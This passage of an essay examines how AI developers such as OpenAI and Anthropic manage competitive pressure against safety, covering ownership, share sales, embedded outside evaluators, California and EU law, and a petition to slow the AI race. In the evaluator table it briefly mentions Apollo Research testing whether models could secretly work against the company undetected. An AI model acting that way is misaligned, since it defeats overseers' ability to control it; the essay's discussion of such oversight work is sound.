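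OpenAI began as a non-profit and has moved towards being an ordinary company in stages. Since October 2025 the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about 26% of a for-profit public benefit corporation, and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors. Another of the Delaware conditions requires those directors to consider only the company's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Ordinary companies have no rule this strict. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

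Employees who own shares are also investors. Most existing Anthropic shareholders can't sell everything for up to 180 days after the listing, although staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. While they still hold shares they can't sell, employees who publicly say that a model is dangerous may reduce the value of their own savings and their colleagues'. OpenAI's staff had a similar interest in November 2023, when many were waiting to sell shares and demanded Altman's return, though they may well have demanded it anyway.

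Shai Bernstein's 2015 study compared firms that went public with firms that planned to but withdrew. After firms went public, their own inventions became less original and skilled inventors left, though the firms also hired new inventors and bought inventions from others. A newly listed AI company might lose safety researchers in the same way, but the study didn't look at safety. Whether ownership weakens or strengthens the effect is very hard to test, because neither company's structure has yet faced a long conflict between safety and keeping up with a rival that is winning.

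### Outsiders with access

An outside tester who can publish their findings has less to lose from a delayed launch than an employee does. The company also risks more by cutting a test short if the tester will report it.

Outside evaluators used to have little formal standing at AI companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had tried some informal checks with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei pledged to give embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Altman promised to do the same. Both companies have now brought in evaluators, but on very different terms.

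| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six researchers | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, privileged legal advice or model designs |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Paid by Anthropic, with which it already does business |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company without its safeguards noticing | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
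| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge. It has let METR's team work inside the company and given up any veto over what they publish (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). It can still require the removal of information in a few predefined categories, but METR may then say whether it thinks the removal was justified (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026, in Spanish). This agreement goes further than any of the twelve companies' frameworks that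 Stelling and colleagues examined, all of which scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Only METR has these rights so far. Smaller evaluators such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture is a poor fit for the scheme because Anthropic says evaluators need financial and operational independence, yet it pays Accenture directly and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter opposing embedded evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

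OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise to give outside auditors the same access as employees. It signed four agreements with evaluators on 16 November and said they fulfilled the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in September. That may be true, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain people and stay for short periods. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Balesni recalls seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, which made little sense to him after Altman's promise. Starting small is defensible, since OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. But the plan is harder to judge because OpenAI has not said when employee-level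 access will follow.

There is unusually good evidence that who pays an evaluator affects what it reports. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

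AI developers still choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but it accepts model access and free computing from the companies it assesses. Anthropic compares its scheme to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, although a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Barkett and colleagues prefer the example of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full.

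Embedded evaluators also have a short track record. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October and November. Under the terms the companies have disclosed, evaluators can publish criticism but can't stop a release, and they don't appear to have delayed one. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that independent auditors can change what companies do, but it is only weak evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes will, because those schemes so far resemble it only slightly.

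### Legal duties

A law can weaken competitive pressure in a way that a company's internal rules can't, because it also applies to rivals. A company that spends a month on a required test doesn't fall behind if its rivals have to do the same.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The state's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

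Beyond any fine, a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would damage its reputation with customers and investors. But California mostly holds companies to whatever they have chosen to write, which gives them a reason to write less. So far, developers have been no more open about revisions to their frameworks than they were before the law took effect. Boeing's history is also a reason for caution, since the company operated under detailed safety laws and its own employees did much of the certification. Of all the moderators, legal duties seem the most likely to affect the whole industry at once, but there is hardly any evidence yet that these laws have changed a release decision.

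### Lowering the pressure itself

Reporting lines, budgets and evaluators all help a company resist pressure. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that employees of AI companies signed in the summer of 2026, aims to reduce the pressure itself by asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing down. The signatories included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

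The petition follows the logic of the race models, and many experts also consider the race dangerous in itself. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6% if governments and companies took no new measures. With practical measures in place, it was no longer among the five risks they rated above 10%. These figures are averages of opinions, and the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a low threshold in an industry where single companies are worth over a trillion dollars. They still suggest experts think outside action would reduce the danger from racing.

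The petition's signers haven't gotten the framework they asked for. Shortly after the petition circulated, President Trump wrote that whoever wins AI "WINS" and repeated that he wouldn't slow AI down.

Critics also object that slowing down would suit the companies now in front. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many people in the industry are sincerely worried but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Leading American developers face cheaper competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a Mozilla report put those models only about four months behind. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious" that calls to slow down came just as Chinese open-weight models were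 undercutting American prices. On 4 June, three days after filing for its share sale, Anthropic called for a way to pause development.

Safety rules can shut out small competitors because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $20 million audit would take 0.03% of annual revenue from a company earning $68 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the third quarter, but half the revenue of a company earning $40 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The problem is harder to solve for an international limit on training, which could keep every company roughly in the position it held when the limit began.

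A company can benefit from a rule that also makes people safer, so its motives don't determine whether the rule is good. Asking whom the rule would restrict is more useful. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would slow its rivals without restricting its own training. A cap on how fast anyone may train would also restrict OpenAI, especially while it was ahead. Anthropic's agreement with METR binds only Anthropic, and a company that only wanted an advantage over its rivals would have had little reason to sign it first.
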